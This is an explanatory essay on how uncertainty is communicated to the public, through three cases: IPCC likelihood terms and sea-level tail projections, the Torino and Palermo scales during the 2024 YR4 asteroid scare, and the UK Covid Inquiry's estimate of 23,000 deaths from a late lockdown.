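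Readers took the words to be less extreme than the IPCC intended, reading "very likely" as less probable and "very unlikely" as more probable. Their interpretations also varied with their politics and their views on climate change. Whatever their views, printing the numerical range in the sentence brought their answers closer to the official meanings, increased agreement among them and helped them to tell the words apart.

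Budescu and a larger team repeated the comparison abroad in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), with more than 10,000 people in 25 samples covering 24 countries and 17 languages. Interpretations again drifted towards 50%, and printing numbers again reduced the drift but did not remove it. The numbers also made interpretations more alike across languages, which matters for a document that governments read in translation. Researchers have since tested words against numbers in intelligence forecasts and on national security officials.

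Choosing stronger words cannot correct this drift towards 50%, because it makes readers underestimate the likelihood of harms that scientists consider nearly certain and overestimate the likelihood of disasters they consider improbable. Most of the volunteers were lay people, and officials who read IPCC reports for work may do better. Still, printing the percentage range beside each term would add only a few characters, and the 2021 summary gives the percentages only in a footnote.

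### How authors use the scales

The scientists who write the reports do not apply the scales consistently either. Some treat likelihood and confidence as two ways of expressing the same judgement, using "very likely" for findings with numbers and "very high confidence" for the rest. Others use likelihood to describe a set of models' results and confidence to describe how far they trust those results. A reader who sees "likely" therefore cannot always tell whether the author has allowed for structural uncertainty.

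The confidence rating "medium evidence, high agreement" can correspond to more than one level of confidence, so authors have to choose one. According to *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, a preprint proposing stricter rules, the system often produces confidence statements that rest on expert judgement rather than a process others could repeat.

The word "likely" has changed meaning between reports. *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users* (Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2023) traces its use in sea-level projections. In the Fifth Assessment of 2013, scientists labelled the range that held the middle 90% of model results only "likely", to allow for faults that all the models might share. On the official scale, "likely" meant a probability of at least 66%. The sea-level scientists later explained in a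 letter to *Science* that they had meant about 66%, with roughly a one-third chance that the actual rise would fall outside the range.

Few users understood this. Kopp and colleagues found five regional assessments that relied on the 2013 numbers and had no IPCC authors. Four read the likely range as having a 90% probability, one read it as 66–100%, and none read it as the scientists had intended. The difference is large for anyone building a sea wall. If the probability outside the range is split evenly between its two ends, the chance of the sea rising above the range is 5% for a 90% range and about 17% for a 66% range.

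These planners read too much certainty into "likely", the opposite of the mistake Budescu's volunteers made. The Sixth Assessment fixed the problem for sea level by using the middle 66% of the distributions, but in the same Summary for Policymakers, the "likely" ranges for future heatwaves and downpours still come from the middle 90% of model results.

### Sea level in 2100

The sea is rising because water expands as it warms and because glaciers and ice sheets are losing ice. Scientists can model most of this well enough to give ranges. The main difficulty is West Antarctica, where much of the ice sheet rests on rock below sea level and is held back by floating ice shelves at its edge. If the shelves break up, the edge may retreat onto deeper ground, where thicker ice flows out faster and causes further retreat. Scientists call this marine ice sheet instability. In a more disputed process,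 marine ice cliff instability, ice cliffs too tall to support their own weight would collapse, and each collapse would expose another unstable cliff.

The table gives the rise in global mean sea level by 2100 compared with the average for 1995–2014.

| Emissions | Processes included | Range | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | Well understood | 0.28–0.55 m | Medium |
| Low | Well understood | 0.32–0.62 m | Medium |
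| Intermediate | Well understood | 0.44–0.76 m | Medium |
| Very high | Well understood | 0.63–1.01 m | Medium |
| Very high | Poorly understood ice-sheet processes as well | 0.63–1.60 m | Low |

The first four are "likely" ranges. The last also runs from the 17th to the 83rd percentile, but the authors did not call it likely because they did not trust the probabilities enough.

They built these ranges with a probability box, or *p-box*. Suppose one ice-sheet model puts the middle 66% of its distribution between 0.6 and 0.9 m, and another puts it between 0.7 and 1.0 m. The box runs from the lowest lower end to the highest upper end, so it spans 0.6 to 1.0 m. Whichever model is right, this range has at least a 66% chance of containing the true value. If a third model includes ice-cliff collapse and has a range of 0.8 to 1.6 m, the box widens to 0.6–1.6 m. The upper end rises sharply while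 the lower end stays the same, much as in the last two rows of the table.

For the medium-confidence ranges, the IPCC drew on two projects that each pooled several ice-sheet models. For the low-confidence range, it added a survey of ice-sheet experts and a single Antarctic model that includes cliff collapse.

Analysts can build a p-box without deciding how probable each model is. The engineers in the flood example did decide, so they could calculate a mean. The IPCC had no agreed weights for the collapse of ice cliffs. Its caution is understandable, because for 2300 under very high emissions, the model with cliff collapse gives at least 9.5 m of sea level rise and every other method gives less than 7 m. Averaging the two would give a figure that neither side expects. But without weights, analysts cannot calculate the expected loss that ordinary cost-benefit analysis requires.

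### What reached the summary

Fox-Kemper, Hewitt and colleagues warned in the technical chapter, *Ocean, Cryosphere and Sea Level Change*, that the likely ranges left out the poorly understood ice-sheet processes. Ice shelves might disintegrate early, both Antarctic instabilities might set in, and Greenland might lose ice faster than projected. Under high emissions, these processes together could add more than one metre to sea level by 2100. They called this a storyline, meaning a physically plausible course of events with no probability attached.

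The Technical Summary kept the low-confidence numbers in its main figures and tables, next to the medium-confidence ones. It also showed when sea level might pass particular heights, such as 1 m, which is useful to planners who know the level at which their barrier fails.

The Summary for Policymakers reduces the tail to one sentence and one dashed line. It states that a sea-level rise "approaching 2 m by 2100" and 5 m by 2150 under very high emissions "cannot be ruled out due to deep uncertainty in ice-sheet processes", and labels this "low confidence". *Deep uncertainty* here means that experts do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model or the right probabilities. The summary keeps the essentials, which are a height, a date, an emissions scenario and a warning about the evidence. It omits the list of physical processes and the low-confidence results for low emissions, in which the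 instabilities add relatively little.

The dashed line is easier to misread than the sentence. Its label begins "Low-likelihood, high-impact storyline". The IPCC defines a low-likelihood outcome as one whose probability is "low or not well known", and Kopp and colleagues point out that "not well known" is the relevant part for the ice sheets. Most people, though, will take the label to mean that scientists have judged the outcome improbable.

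The highest line on the graph marks the 83rd percentile of the low-confidence projections. Under the most pessimistic of the underlying distributions, there is about a one-in-six chance that the sea will rise above that line, so it is not a worst case. The graph shows sea level relative to 1900, while the text uses a 1995–2014 baseline, so every figure on the graph is about 0.16 m higher than its counterpart in the text.

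Future emissions add further uncertainty. The IPCC does not assign probabilities to its emissions scenarios, and Kopp and colleagues note that current policies lead to emissions well below the very high scenario and significantly above the low one. Those are the only two scenarios with low-confidence projections. Nobody has estimated, even roughly, the level of emissions between them at which the instabilities would become a major factor.

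### Whether to show the tail

The IPCC has handled a possible collapse in West Antarctica in several ways. Its first three assessments, from 1990 to 2001, left rapid ice loss out of the projection tables and called a large contribution this century "unlikely", "low" in likelihood or "very unlikely". By 2007, satellites had recorded changes that the ice-sheet models could not explain. The Fourth Assessment concluded that it could not assess the likelihood, so it gave neither a best estimate nor a likely range for sea level. It calculated that faster ice flow might add as much as 0.17 m, but left this amount out of the totals. A column heading in the policy version stated that the figures excluded "future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow".

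Some scientists thought this refusal was courageous. Others objected that a range that included only some ice-sheet processes would confuse people, and Kopp and colleagues suspect that some users planned from the partial range alone. The British government's 2009 assessment did better by using the extra ice flow as a point of comparison for a high-end scenario meant for contingency planning.

In 2013 the IPCC returned to likely ranges and added a caveat that the collapse of Antarctic ice resting below sea level could add several tenths of a metre to sea level. The caveat appeared in the chapter, in its table and in the summary's table. Four of the five regional assessments that misread or reinterpreted the likely range made some allowance for such a collapse, but only one of them cited the caveat as a reason, so the verbal warning had little visible effect on its intended readers.

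The best argument for leaving the tail out is that people often repeat a number without its caveats. The low-confidence range depends heavily on one Antarctic model and one survey, but a figure such as 2 m looks as reliable to a planner as 1.01 m. When scientists advising the state of Maryland drafted their 2018 assessment, they first put projections with and without cliff collapse in tables. They then moved the projections with cliff collapse into the text because they feared readers would miss the difference in confidence.

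The IPCC's sentence similarly lost qualifiers when others summarised it. The International Cryosphere Climate Initiative's *IPCC Sixth Assessment Report (AR6) Release of WG1 Report*, a campaign network's digest, explained that the ice-sheet processes were poorly understood and that extreme loss could not be ruled out. But it then said that such loss "could lead to 2 meters" by 2100, omitting "approaching" and the confidence level. The climate scientists' blog RealClimate (2021), which listed the new scenario among its top three impressions of the report, kept "approaching" and the mention of deep uncertainty but also left out the confidence level.

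However, people still plan for the tail when an assessment leaves the number out, so they have to find one elsewhere. After 2013, California and New York City took their high-end scenarios from a United States government estimate that the maximum plausible sea-level rise by 2100 was 2.5 m. In 2022, federal scientists used the Sixth Assessment to cut their highest scenario to 2.0 m. At least in this instance, publishing a low-confidence estimate of the tail made official planning less extreme.

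Some decisions also depend on the tail. Suppose a port can spend an extra £0.1bn on a higher wall that would prevent a £5bn loss if the sea rose by more than 1 m. The extra height is worth it if the chance of such a rise is above 2%. Even if emissions were certain to be very high, the port's engineers could infer from the likely range only that the chance is between zero and about 17%. They cannot settle the question by calculation, but they can watch what happens in Antarctica and lay foundations strong enough to take a higher wall later. They would have no reason to pay for those foundations if they believed the sea could rise by no more than 1.01 m.

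The case for showing the tail is therefore stronger than the case for omitting it, provided that the confidence level and the emissions scenario appear beside the number and not in a note. The Hong Kong Observatory, the city's weather service, does this on its public page. It draws the low-confidence projection in grey next to the coloured likely ranges and labels it "Low Confidence". It also shows both the median and a range, so readers don't have to guess which part of the distribution a single dashed line represents.

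Planners differ in how much of the tail they need to consider, and the IPCC now offers some advice on this. Its 2019 special report on the oceans suggested that people planning something easy to adapt could use the likely range, while those responsible for critical infrastructure should also consider higher values. California's 2018 guidance already had a similar rule. It recommends the 83rd percentile for projects with low risk aversion and the 2.5 m scenario for those with extremely high risk aversion. This lets decision-makers apply their own attitude to risk, as Paté-Cornell says they should.

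It is too early to tell whether the 2021 presentation works better than the old caveats. Kopp and colleagues are hopeful, but most of them worked on the sea-level chapter, and they acknowledge that planners' use of the presentation still needs study. They propose checking whether people writing future regional assessments interpret the likely range correctly and consider outcomes well above it.

### The Seventh Assessment

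The outline that governments agreed in 2025 gives more space to low-likelihood, high-impact events. One chapter of the physical-science report will cover them together with abrupt changes and tipping points, which the 2021 report covered in several chapters. Lead authors from all three working groups held their first joint meeting in December 2025, according to IISD.

Governments have not settled when they will vote on the next summary, and it is not known how the summary will describe the tail. They disagree about whether all three reports should be ready for the 2028 review of progress under the Paris Agreement. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists the four timetables that delegates were considering in October, all of which put the physical-science report in April or May 2028.

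On 4 December 2026 a resumed online session agreed a budget for 2027, which lets the work continue, but deferred talks on the timetable to a March meeting in Singapore. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the physical-science group, considers the IPCC's announcement of the deal "optimistic" and expects the work to go on "under very difficult conditions". Planners who need a high-end figure for sea level before 2028 will have to use the one from 2021 or find their own.

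## Asteroid 2024 YR4: one scale for specialists and another for the public

Sea-level projections are uncertain mainly because scientists disagree about how ice sheets behave. Astronomers have no comparable disagreement about gravity, so their doubt about whether an asteroid will hit Earth is mostly parameter uncertainty, caused by small errors in measuring the asteroid's position. Specialists use the Palermo scale, which compares an asteroid's threat with the ordinary risk of impacts, while the public gets the Torino scale, which rates the threat in whole numbers from 0 to 10.

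Both scales had a rare test in early 2025. A telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, two days after it passed Earth. It was about 60 m across, three times the width of the object that exploded over Chelyabinsk in Russia in 2013 and injured more than 1,500 people. Its estimated chance of hitting Earth on 22 December 2032 had risen to 3.1% by 18 February, but fell to 0.004% within six days.

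### Why the probability rises before it falls

Each telescope image gives an asteroid's position in the sky at one moment, with a small error, so many slightly different orbits fit the observations. Analysts project these orbits forward to the date of a close approach. The impact probability is the share that hit Earth, with better-fitting orbits counting for more. For 2024 YR4, the possible positions in December 2032 formed a long, thin line, because astronomers knew the asteroid's path better than they knew when it would reach each point on it.

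Suppose the line is 1.28 million km long and the asteroid is equally likely to be anywhere on it. Earth is about 12,800 km wide and covers 1% of the line, so the chance of a collision is 1%. New observations then rule out half the line. If Earth is in the half that remains, the chance doubles to 2%, and another halving could raise it to 4%. If the asteroid is going to miss, observations will eventually rule out the part of the line that contains Earth, and the chance will drop to zero.

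A rise in the impact probability does not mean that another rise is likely. Each time the range of the asteroid's possible positions is halved, Earth is as likely to be in the discarded half as in the remaining one, so a 1% probability becomes either 2% or zero, and the average is still 1%.

### The Torino scale

The International Astronomical Union adopted the Torino scale in 1999. An asteroid's level depends on its impact probability and the energy it would release. The table condenses the official descriptions published by CNEOS, NASA's Center for Near-Earth Object Studies.

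| Level | Zone | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | White: no hazard | The chance of a collision is effectively zero, or the object is too small to matter |
| 1 | Green: normal | A routine discovery, with a collision extremely unlikely |
| 2 | Yellow: meriting attention by astronomers | A somewhat close pass, with a collision very unlikely |
| 3 | Yellow | At least a 1% chance of a collision that could cause localised destruction |
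| 4 | Yellow | At least a 1% chance of a collision that could cause regional devastation |
| 5 | Orange: threatening | A serious but uncertain threat of regional devastation |
| 6 | Orange | A serious but uncertain threat of global catastrophe |
| 7 | Orange | A very close encounter this century, with an unprecedented but uncertain threat of global catastrophe |
| 8 | Red: certain collision | Localised destruction |
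| 9 | Red | Regional devastation |
| 10 | Red | A global climatic catastrophe |

The full descriptions of levels 3 and 4 add that new observations will most likely return the asteroid to level 0, and that the public and officials should pay attention if the encounter is less than a decade away. Rayl (2005) reported a revision that changed the label for levels 2 to 4 from the original, more alarming "meriting concern" to "meriting attention by astronomers" but left the calculations unchanged.

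Specialists find the Torino scale too crude for their own work. In *Quantifying the Risk Posed by Potential Earth Impacts*, Chesley, Chodas and colleagues (2002) pointed out that two almost identical risks can fall on opposite sides of a boundary. The bands in national risk registers have the same problem. Neighbouring regions of the Torino chart do not always have consecutive numbers, so an asteroid can jump from level 1 to level 3. The scale also leaves out the time until impact, so an impact in 90 days gets the same level as one in 90 years. Chesley and colleagues thought this simplicity made the scale more effective with the public, but they wanted a continuous scale for ranking large numbers of objects.

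### The Palermo scale and its background rate

They proposed the Palermo scale, which they did not intend for the public:

Palermo value = log₁₀ [impact probability ÷ (background rate × years until the date)]

The background rate is the yearly chance that any object will hit Earth with at least as much energy as the asteroid would. Chesley and colleagues set it at 0.03 × E^(−0.8), where E is the energy in megatons of TNT. A Palermo scale value of 0 means that the asteroid is as threatening as all the other objects that might hit with at least that much energy before the date of its possible impact. At −2 it is a hundredth as threatening, and at +1 ten times.

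News reports put the energy of 2024 YR4 at about 7.7 megatons, close to what a 55 m rock of the paper's standard density would release at 17 km/s. For that energy, the formula gives a background rate of 0.0059 a year, or one impact every 170 years. When the asteroid's impact probability peaked at 3.1%, the possible impact was 7.84 years away, and the background chance over that time was 4.6%. The asteroid's probability was therefore about two-thirds of the background chance (0.67), and the logarithm of 0.67 is −0.17.

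Farnocchia, a CNEOS analyst, gave a very different background rate that same month. *Potential impactor 2024 YR4*, Farnocchia's slides for the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), put the average interval between impacts of this size at about 5,000 years. At that rate, the background chance of such an impact before the date was only 0.16%, which made the asteroid 20 times as threatening as the background and gave it a Palermo value of +1.30.

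The table applies both rates throughout the episode, using 7.7 megatons and NASA's probabilities.

| Date | Probability | NASA's Torino level | Palermo value, one impact in 170 years | Palermo value, one impact in 5,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 December 2024 | about 0.05% | 0 | −1.97 | −0.50 |
| 21 January 2025 | 0.55% | 1 | −0.93 | +0.54 |
| 29 January | 1.3% | 3 | −0.55 | +0.92 |
| 18 February | 3.1% | 3 | −0.17 | +1.30 |
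| 24 February | 0.004% | 0 | −3.06 | −1.59 |

Chesley and colleagues suggested that any asteroid above 0 deserves public attention and perhaps concern. At the formula's rate, 2024 YR4 never exceeded 0. At the slower rate, it had done so by 21 January, before NASA issued any formal notice. Uncertainty about the asteroid's size mattered less than the choice of rate. With the formula's rate, sizes of 40–90 m give peak values from about −0.5 to +0.35, while changing the rate moves the value by almost 1.5.

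The slower rate looks more plausible for objects of this size. The formula is a simple curve that Chesley and colleagues fitted to a 1994 estimate based largely on craters on the Moon. It has to cover everything from small fireballs to global catastrophes. Farnocchia also points out that if such an impact happens once in 5,000 years, an asteroid with a 1% chance of causing one should turn up about every 50 years, since only one in a hundred of these asteroids hits. By the same reasoning, the formula implies one such asteroid every 1.7 years. In the past 25 years, only 2024 YR4 and the larger asteroid Apophis have reached level 3 or above. But this evidence is weak because older surveys missed most small asteroids.

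One reason to keep the old formula is that a fixed rate lets astronomers compare objects found decades apart. As with the reactor designs, a uniform error would not change the ranking. But if the formula is 30 times too high for small asteroids and roughly right for large ones, small ones will rank too low, and a specialist who sees only "−0.17" cannot tell.

The background rate is also irrelevant to some decisions. A government considering a mission to deflect an asteroid needs to know the expected damage, which does not depend on how common other asteroids are. Chesley and colleagues proposed a measure for this too, the impact probability multiplied by the energy. For 2024 YR4 it peaked at 240 kilotons. They thought anything above 10 kilotons in the next few decades should "at least raise eyebrows" among professionals.

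### Three centres and one threshold

Three centres calculate impact probabilities independently: NASA's CNEOS, a European Space Agency (ESA) centre in Italy, and NEODyS, also in Italy. Borzych (2025), in *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*, NASA's review of the case, reports that their first estimates were within 20% of one another. The two European estimates were slightly higher and put the asteroid at level 1 on the Torino scale, while NASA's left it at level 0. A 20% difference in probability is less than 0.1 on the Palermo scale.

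CNEOS moved the asteroid to Torino scale level 1 on 29 December. The estimated impact probability had risen about twentyfold by late January, but the level stayed at 1 until the probability crossed 1%, when CNEOS raised the level to 3.

Shortly before that, the centres had disagreed by more. Around 22 January, CNEOS estimated 0.5%, NEODyS 0.89% and ESA 0.99%. They had trusted different observations, because some observatories had reported no error estimates and others had used outdated star catalogues. Analysts from the three centres met on 22 and 23 January to compare their data. According to Farnocchia's slides, they agreed that minor differences were acceptable but that 1% "should be crossed at the same time". All three estimates crossed 1% on 27 January.

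This agreement prevented NASA from announcing level 1 on the same day that ESA announced level 3. The centres kept their own methods, so the convergence probably reflected better handling of the data as well as a wish for consistency. Someone who saw only the shared level could not have known that analysts' estimates had differed by a factor of two a few days earlier. The estimates differed again at the peak on 18 February, with CNEOS at 3.1%, ESA at 2.8% and NEODyS at 2.3%.

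The 1% threshold mattered because governments and space agencies had agreed in advance what would happen when an asteroid's impact probability reached it. NASA had to notify its leaders and other federal agencies, which it did on 28 January. IAWN had to warn the United Nations about any such object larger than 10 m, which it did on 29 January, for the first time outside an exercise. The UN informed its member states the next day. A new US administration had taken office on 20 January, and its staff did not know the procedures. Because the threshold was fixed, nobody had to persuade them that a 1.3% chance of impact justified a notification.

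IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) is a good example of a layered document. A short table at the top gives the probability, date, regions at risk, size, likely damage and when to expect new information, and the details follow. IAWN also warned that the probability might rise to "a couple tens of percent" by the end of the observing period, but would more likely fall below 1%.

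A separate body, the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, has three thresholds for planning a mission to a threatening asteroid: an impact probability above 1%, a size above 50 m and an impact within 50 years. 2024 YR4 met the first and third, but its estimated size of 40–90 m could have been above or below the 50 m threshold. The thresholds are only guidance, and the group decided to wait until late April or early May, when the asteroid would fade from view.

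Waiting was reasonable because astronomers would be collecting the most useful information anyway, and a three-month delay would use little of the eight years available. But it also left less time to prepare a spacecraft. A NASA team later worked out that a spacecraft would ideally have launched in December 2025 to reach the asteroid well before its next pass in 2028, and the team's leader said nobody could currently build one that fast.

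### The map that NASA did not publish

If 2024 YR4 hit Earth, it would hit somewhere along a narrow strip called the risk corridor. IAWN listed the regions on it: the eastern Pacific, northern South America, the Atlantic, Africa, the Arabian Sea and South Asia. NASA did not publish a map. Lindley Johnson, its former planetary defence officer, told some outside organisations that it was too early to put one online because it would contain large errors and the risk would probably soon disappear.

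NASA also thought a map would mislead people. A line across Africa shows where the asteroid would land if it hit, but not the much longer stretch of space through which it could pass safely. Someone in Lagos who saw the line might remember the location and forget the 97% chance of a miss.

An amateur scientist posted a map of the corridor anyway. It was fairly accurate at the time, but a newspaper redrew it with the corridor crossing several countries that were not on the original, and some smaller newspapers copied the mistake. Withholding the official map therefore did not stop people from misreading one, much as planners found high-end sea-level figures elsewhere when the IPCC did not supply them. A newspaper could have redrawn an official map just as badly, but readers and editors could have checked the redrawn version against the official one.

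NASA could also have published the corridor with the risk to a single place. For the largest plausible asteroid size, IAWN expected blast damage up to 50 km from the impact. If the corridor was 20,000 km long and an impact was equally likely anywhere along it, then even when the impact probability peaked at 3.1%, a town on the line had a chance of damage of 3.1% × 100 ÷ 20,000, or about one in 6,500. This rough figure would have been more informative for residents than a map alone or a list of continents.

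### Explaining the changing number

Borzych found that reporters often asked why the probability kept changing. It changed because astronomers were learning more. The asteroid was always going to miss, so the uncertainty was epistemic. The reporters' question is understandable, because a percentage attached to an asteroid sounds like a property of the asteroid.

Readers can mistake the rise in impact probability for a trend. One reader commenting on the updates page of ESA (2025) imagined the probability growing at the same pace each month and concluded that it would exceed 50% by 2032. ESA illustrated the real process with a graph that showed the range of possible positions shrinking, next to a line representing Earth. It also advised its European partners to point out that a 1% chance of impact means a 99% chance of a miss. This is true and reassuring, but it does not explain why 1% might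 become 3% the following week.

Telling people beforehand how the impact probability is likely to change works better. Farnocchia simulated future observations and found that the probability would most likely fall below 0.1%, but could exceed 20% in the worst case. Anyone who had read IAWN's similar warning in January had reason not to be surprised when the probability rose to 3.1%. The simulations also helped NASA's planetary defence office advise the agency's leaders.

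The timing of observations made the climb look more dramatic. Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues (2026) explain in *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* that a full moon stopped observations for about a week in February. When observing resumed, the asteroid was so faint that astronomers needed some of the largest telescopes on Earth, which soon supplied the measurements that ruled out an impact. The impact probability fell from 1.5% on 19 February to 0.28% the next day, according to BBC Sky at Night Magazine's *Phew! 'City killer' asteroid won't hit our Moon after all*. IAWN issued its *Final Notification* (2025) on 24 February.

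### NASA's verdict on itself

Borzych concludes that the episode was "generally a public relations success", because NASA and ESA shared accurate information openly and most news reports were not sensational. One criticism in the review is that NASA needed senior managers' approval before posting summaries, so ESA released information earlier, and a few outlets took NASA's silence for a lack of interest. Some organisations also felt they had lost credit for their early work because of the effort to keep a single narrative. CNEOS suggested approving basic facts in advance, such as the current probability and Torino level, so that staff could post them immediately.

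Borzych's verdict deserves some caution, partly because he was an Air Force colonel on assignment to the NASA office whose work he was reviewing. He interviewed 36 people involved in planetary defence and went through about 900 emails and many news reports. These sources are good evidence of what officials did and what journalists wrote, but they do not show whether the public understood a 3.1% chance.

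A more serious criticism is that, among the specialists, nobody alerted the operators of the Goldstone radar in California in time. Radar can measure an asteroid's distance very precisely, and Goldstone might have ruled out the impact before New Year, but it could have observed 2024 YR4 only until about 29 December. NASA raised the asteroid to Torino level 1 that same day, but the orbit centres had received an internal alert soon after the discovery because the Palermo value was already above −2.

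The asteroid therefore stood out on the continuous scale while radar observations were still possible, but the alert went only to the people calculating orbits. Borzych doubts that Goldstone would have succeeded even with a warning, because its three operators were away for the holidays and the asteroid's importance was not yet certain. NASA and IAWN have since experimented with wider alerts at Torino level 1, but for 2024 YR4 an alert based on NASA's own Torino level would still have come too late for radar observations.

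### The Moon

As the risk to Earth disappeared, the chance that the asteroid would hit the Moon rose from 1.7% in late February 2025 to 4.3% in June. A lunar impact could have sent debris towards satellites. But the agreed thresholds covered only Earth, and neither IAWN nor NASA's planetary defence office had instructions to monitor lunar impacts. The lunar probability therefore triggered no formal notices, even though it was higher than the peak probability for Earth.

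By then the asteroid was too faint for ground-based telescopes to see again until 2028. de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues (2026), in *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, detected it with the James Webb Space Telescope on 18 and 26 February 2026. They published enough detail for a reader to reproduce the change in the odds. On the axis they used, the asteroid would hit the Moon if its position fell between 257,870 and 260,500 km. Before the new observations, the best estimate was 269,000 km with a standard error of 23,000 km, and a normal distribution puts about 4% of its probability in that range. Afterwards, the estimate was 280,610 km with a standard error of 720 km, which puts the range 28 standard errors away. De Wit and colleagues now expect the asteroid to pass about 22,900 km from the Moon's centre.

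## The Covid-19 Inquiry's figure of 23,000 deaths

England went into lockdown on 23 March 2020. Any figure for the lives that earlier action, such as locking down a week sooner, would have saved has to come from a model, because nobody can observe what would have happened. Astronomers only had to wait to learn that 2024 YR4 would miss Earth, but if a summary overstates the number of lives saved, later events will not expose the mistake.

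The best-known figure of this kind is 23,000 deaths, which came from an academic paper. A scientist included it in evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, and in November 2025 the Inquiry reported that modelling had "established" it. Three months later the statistics regulator found that the Inquiry had overstated the figure's certainty and misdescribed what it measured. The misdescription originated in the paper, which had not stated its counterfactual clearly.

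### What the model estimated

*Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (Knock, Whittles and colleagues, 2021) models the epidemic in each of England's seven health service regions. The model divides people by age, with separate groups for care home staff and residents. It tracks how many are susceptible, newly infected, infectious or recovered, and how many are in hospital. The team, mostly at Imperial College London, fitted the model to records of deaths, hospital admissions and test results, then reran it with the lockdown on a different date.

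Locking down a week earlier "could have reduced" deaths up to 1 July 2020 from an estimated 48,600 to 25,600 (95% interval 15,900 to 38,400). The central estimate is therefore 23,000 deaths avoided, with a range of 10,200 to 32,700 if 48,600 is treated as exact. Locking down a week later would have raised deaths by 84,200, to 132,800. The later lockdown has the larger effect because infections were growing exponentially, so each extra week added more infections than the week before.

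The paper warned that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave unless the autumn restrictions had come earlier too. The figure of 23,000 is the difference in deaths by 1 July, and the difference by the following spring could have been smaller.

The interval reflects uncertainty about the model's parameters but not about its structure. Knock and colleagues acknowledged that they simplified the model by pooling all the care homes in a region, leaving out households and infections caught in hospital, and treating each region as isolated from the others. Different modelling choices can change the estimate considerably. In the version of the analysis first released in 2020, an earlier lockdown cut deaths from 36,700 to 15,700, a fall of 57%, compared with 47% in the published version. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* (2022) used a separate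 model and put the number of deaths avoided by 1 June at about 34,000. That is above the top of the Imperial model's range, even though the Imperial estimate covers an extra month.

### From the witness statement to the headlines

The epidemiologist Neil Ferguson, a co-author of the paper, gave the Inquiry the result. Ferguson (2023) covered it in one sentence of *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson*, which is well over a hundred pages long. He wrote that moving the lockdown from 23 to 16 March would have reduced deaths by 48%. He cited the paper but gave neither its interval nor a number of deaths.

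He also gave a different period, up to the end of November 2020. The 48% does not fit that period well, because England had recorded more than 66,000 Covid deaths by 2 December and 23,000 is only about 35% of that. The saving could have reached 48% only if earlier action had also reduced deaths in the autumn, but Ferguson says the autumn wave grew slightly faster in the model. The Inquiry applied the 48% to deaths up to 1 July, where it nearly matches the paper's 47%.

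On 20 November 2025 the Inquiry published a report of about 800 pages on political decision-making, with an executive summary. It also published a shorter digest, the *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*, and a *Module 2 Report* statement by its chair, Baroness Hallett. The four texts express very different degrees of certainty.

| Text | How it puts the result |
|---|---|
| Full report | It is "estimated" that locking down a week earlier "could have" led to 23,000 fewer deaths |
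| Executive summary | "Modelling has established" that deaths "would have been reduced by 48%", or about 23,000 |
| "In Brief" summary | "Modelling shows" that there "would have been" about 23,000 fewer deaths |
| Hallett's statement | The delay "may have cost lives", and "the evidence suggests" that deaths "would have been reduced by 48%" |

The sentences in the three shorter texts give no interval, but they do state that the figure applies to England and to the first wave, two limits that are easy to omit.

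News reports differed in how carefully they qualified the figure. Hong Kong public broadcaster RTHK's *UK Covid inquiry says lockdown delay cost 23,000 lives* (2025) left the model, and the country and period the figure covered, out of its headline, though its opening sentence named the country. The Irish Times' *UK Covid inquiry* (2025) was more careful than the executive summary, saying in its headline that an earlier lockdown "may have saved" 23,000 lives. BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* reported that the week's delay "led to 23,000 more deaths", but explained that the Inquiry was not claiming an earlier lockdown would have reduced the toll for the whole pandemic, which killed 227,000 people in the UK. This explanation restored some of the paper's warning about the second wave.

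A minister deciding whether to act faster next time would draw the same lesson from 10,200 deaths as from 32,700, so the missing interval makes no difference to them. It matters more to anyone who uses the number to measure blame. Deborah Doyle, of a group for bereaved families, told the BBC that "we now know" many of their relatives would still be alive under different leadership. If the model is sound, "many" is true across the whole interval, but the number of families affected varies by a factor of three.

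### The regulator's letter and the Inquiry's reply

The Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official statistics in the UK, wrote to the Inquiry on 19 February 2026 after receiving a complaint. It has no formal authority over the Inquiry's reports, so it gave its view as advice. It did not question the Inquiry's conclusions about when lockdown should have begun.

The letter's first finding was that the words "established" and "would have been reduced" overstated confidence in the 48% figure. The letter distinguished uncertainty that an interval can express from the broader uncertainty in a model's assumptions, and said that the executive summary did not sufficiently convey the uncertainty in the analysis. The main body of the report did take steps to convey it.

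The other finding concerned the counterfactual. On 16 March 2020 the government announced voluntary measures, including household quarantine and social distancing, and the compulsory lockdown followed a week later. According to the executive summary, there would have been 23,000 fewer deaths if the lockdown had begun on 16 March. When the regulator asked Ferguson, he confirmed that the modelling had brought both sets of measures forward by a week, the voluntary ones to 9 March and the lockdown to 16 March.

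An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose 1,000 people caught the virus on 9 March and daily infections were doubling every four days, Ferguson's estimate for mid-March. By 16 March there would be about 3,400 new infections a day. The table shows new infections on the day lockdown begins, under two assumptions about how well the voluntary measures work.

| Effect of the voluntary measures | Real dates | Lockdown alone moved to 16 March | Both moved a week earlier |
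|---|---|---|---|
| Infections double once a week | 6,800 | 3,400 | 2,000 |
| Infections stop growing | 3,400 | 3,400 | 1,000 |

In the first row, moving the lockdown alone halves the level of infection at which it starts, while moving both measures cuts it by about 70%. In the second row, moving both still cuts it by 70%, but moving only the lockdown does not lower it. An earlier lockdown would still save some lives in that case, because infections would start to fall a week sooner, but most of the benefit would come from giving the voluntary advice earlier.

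Future ministers will have to choose between early advice and early compulsion, so they need to know how many lives each would have saved. Hallett said that if the measures of 16 March had come sooner, the lockdown might have been shorter or even unnecessary. The figure of 23,000 combines the effects of both, so it cannot show how many lives an earlier lockdown alone would have saved. Neither the regulator nor the Inquiry has offered a separate estimate.

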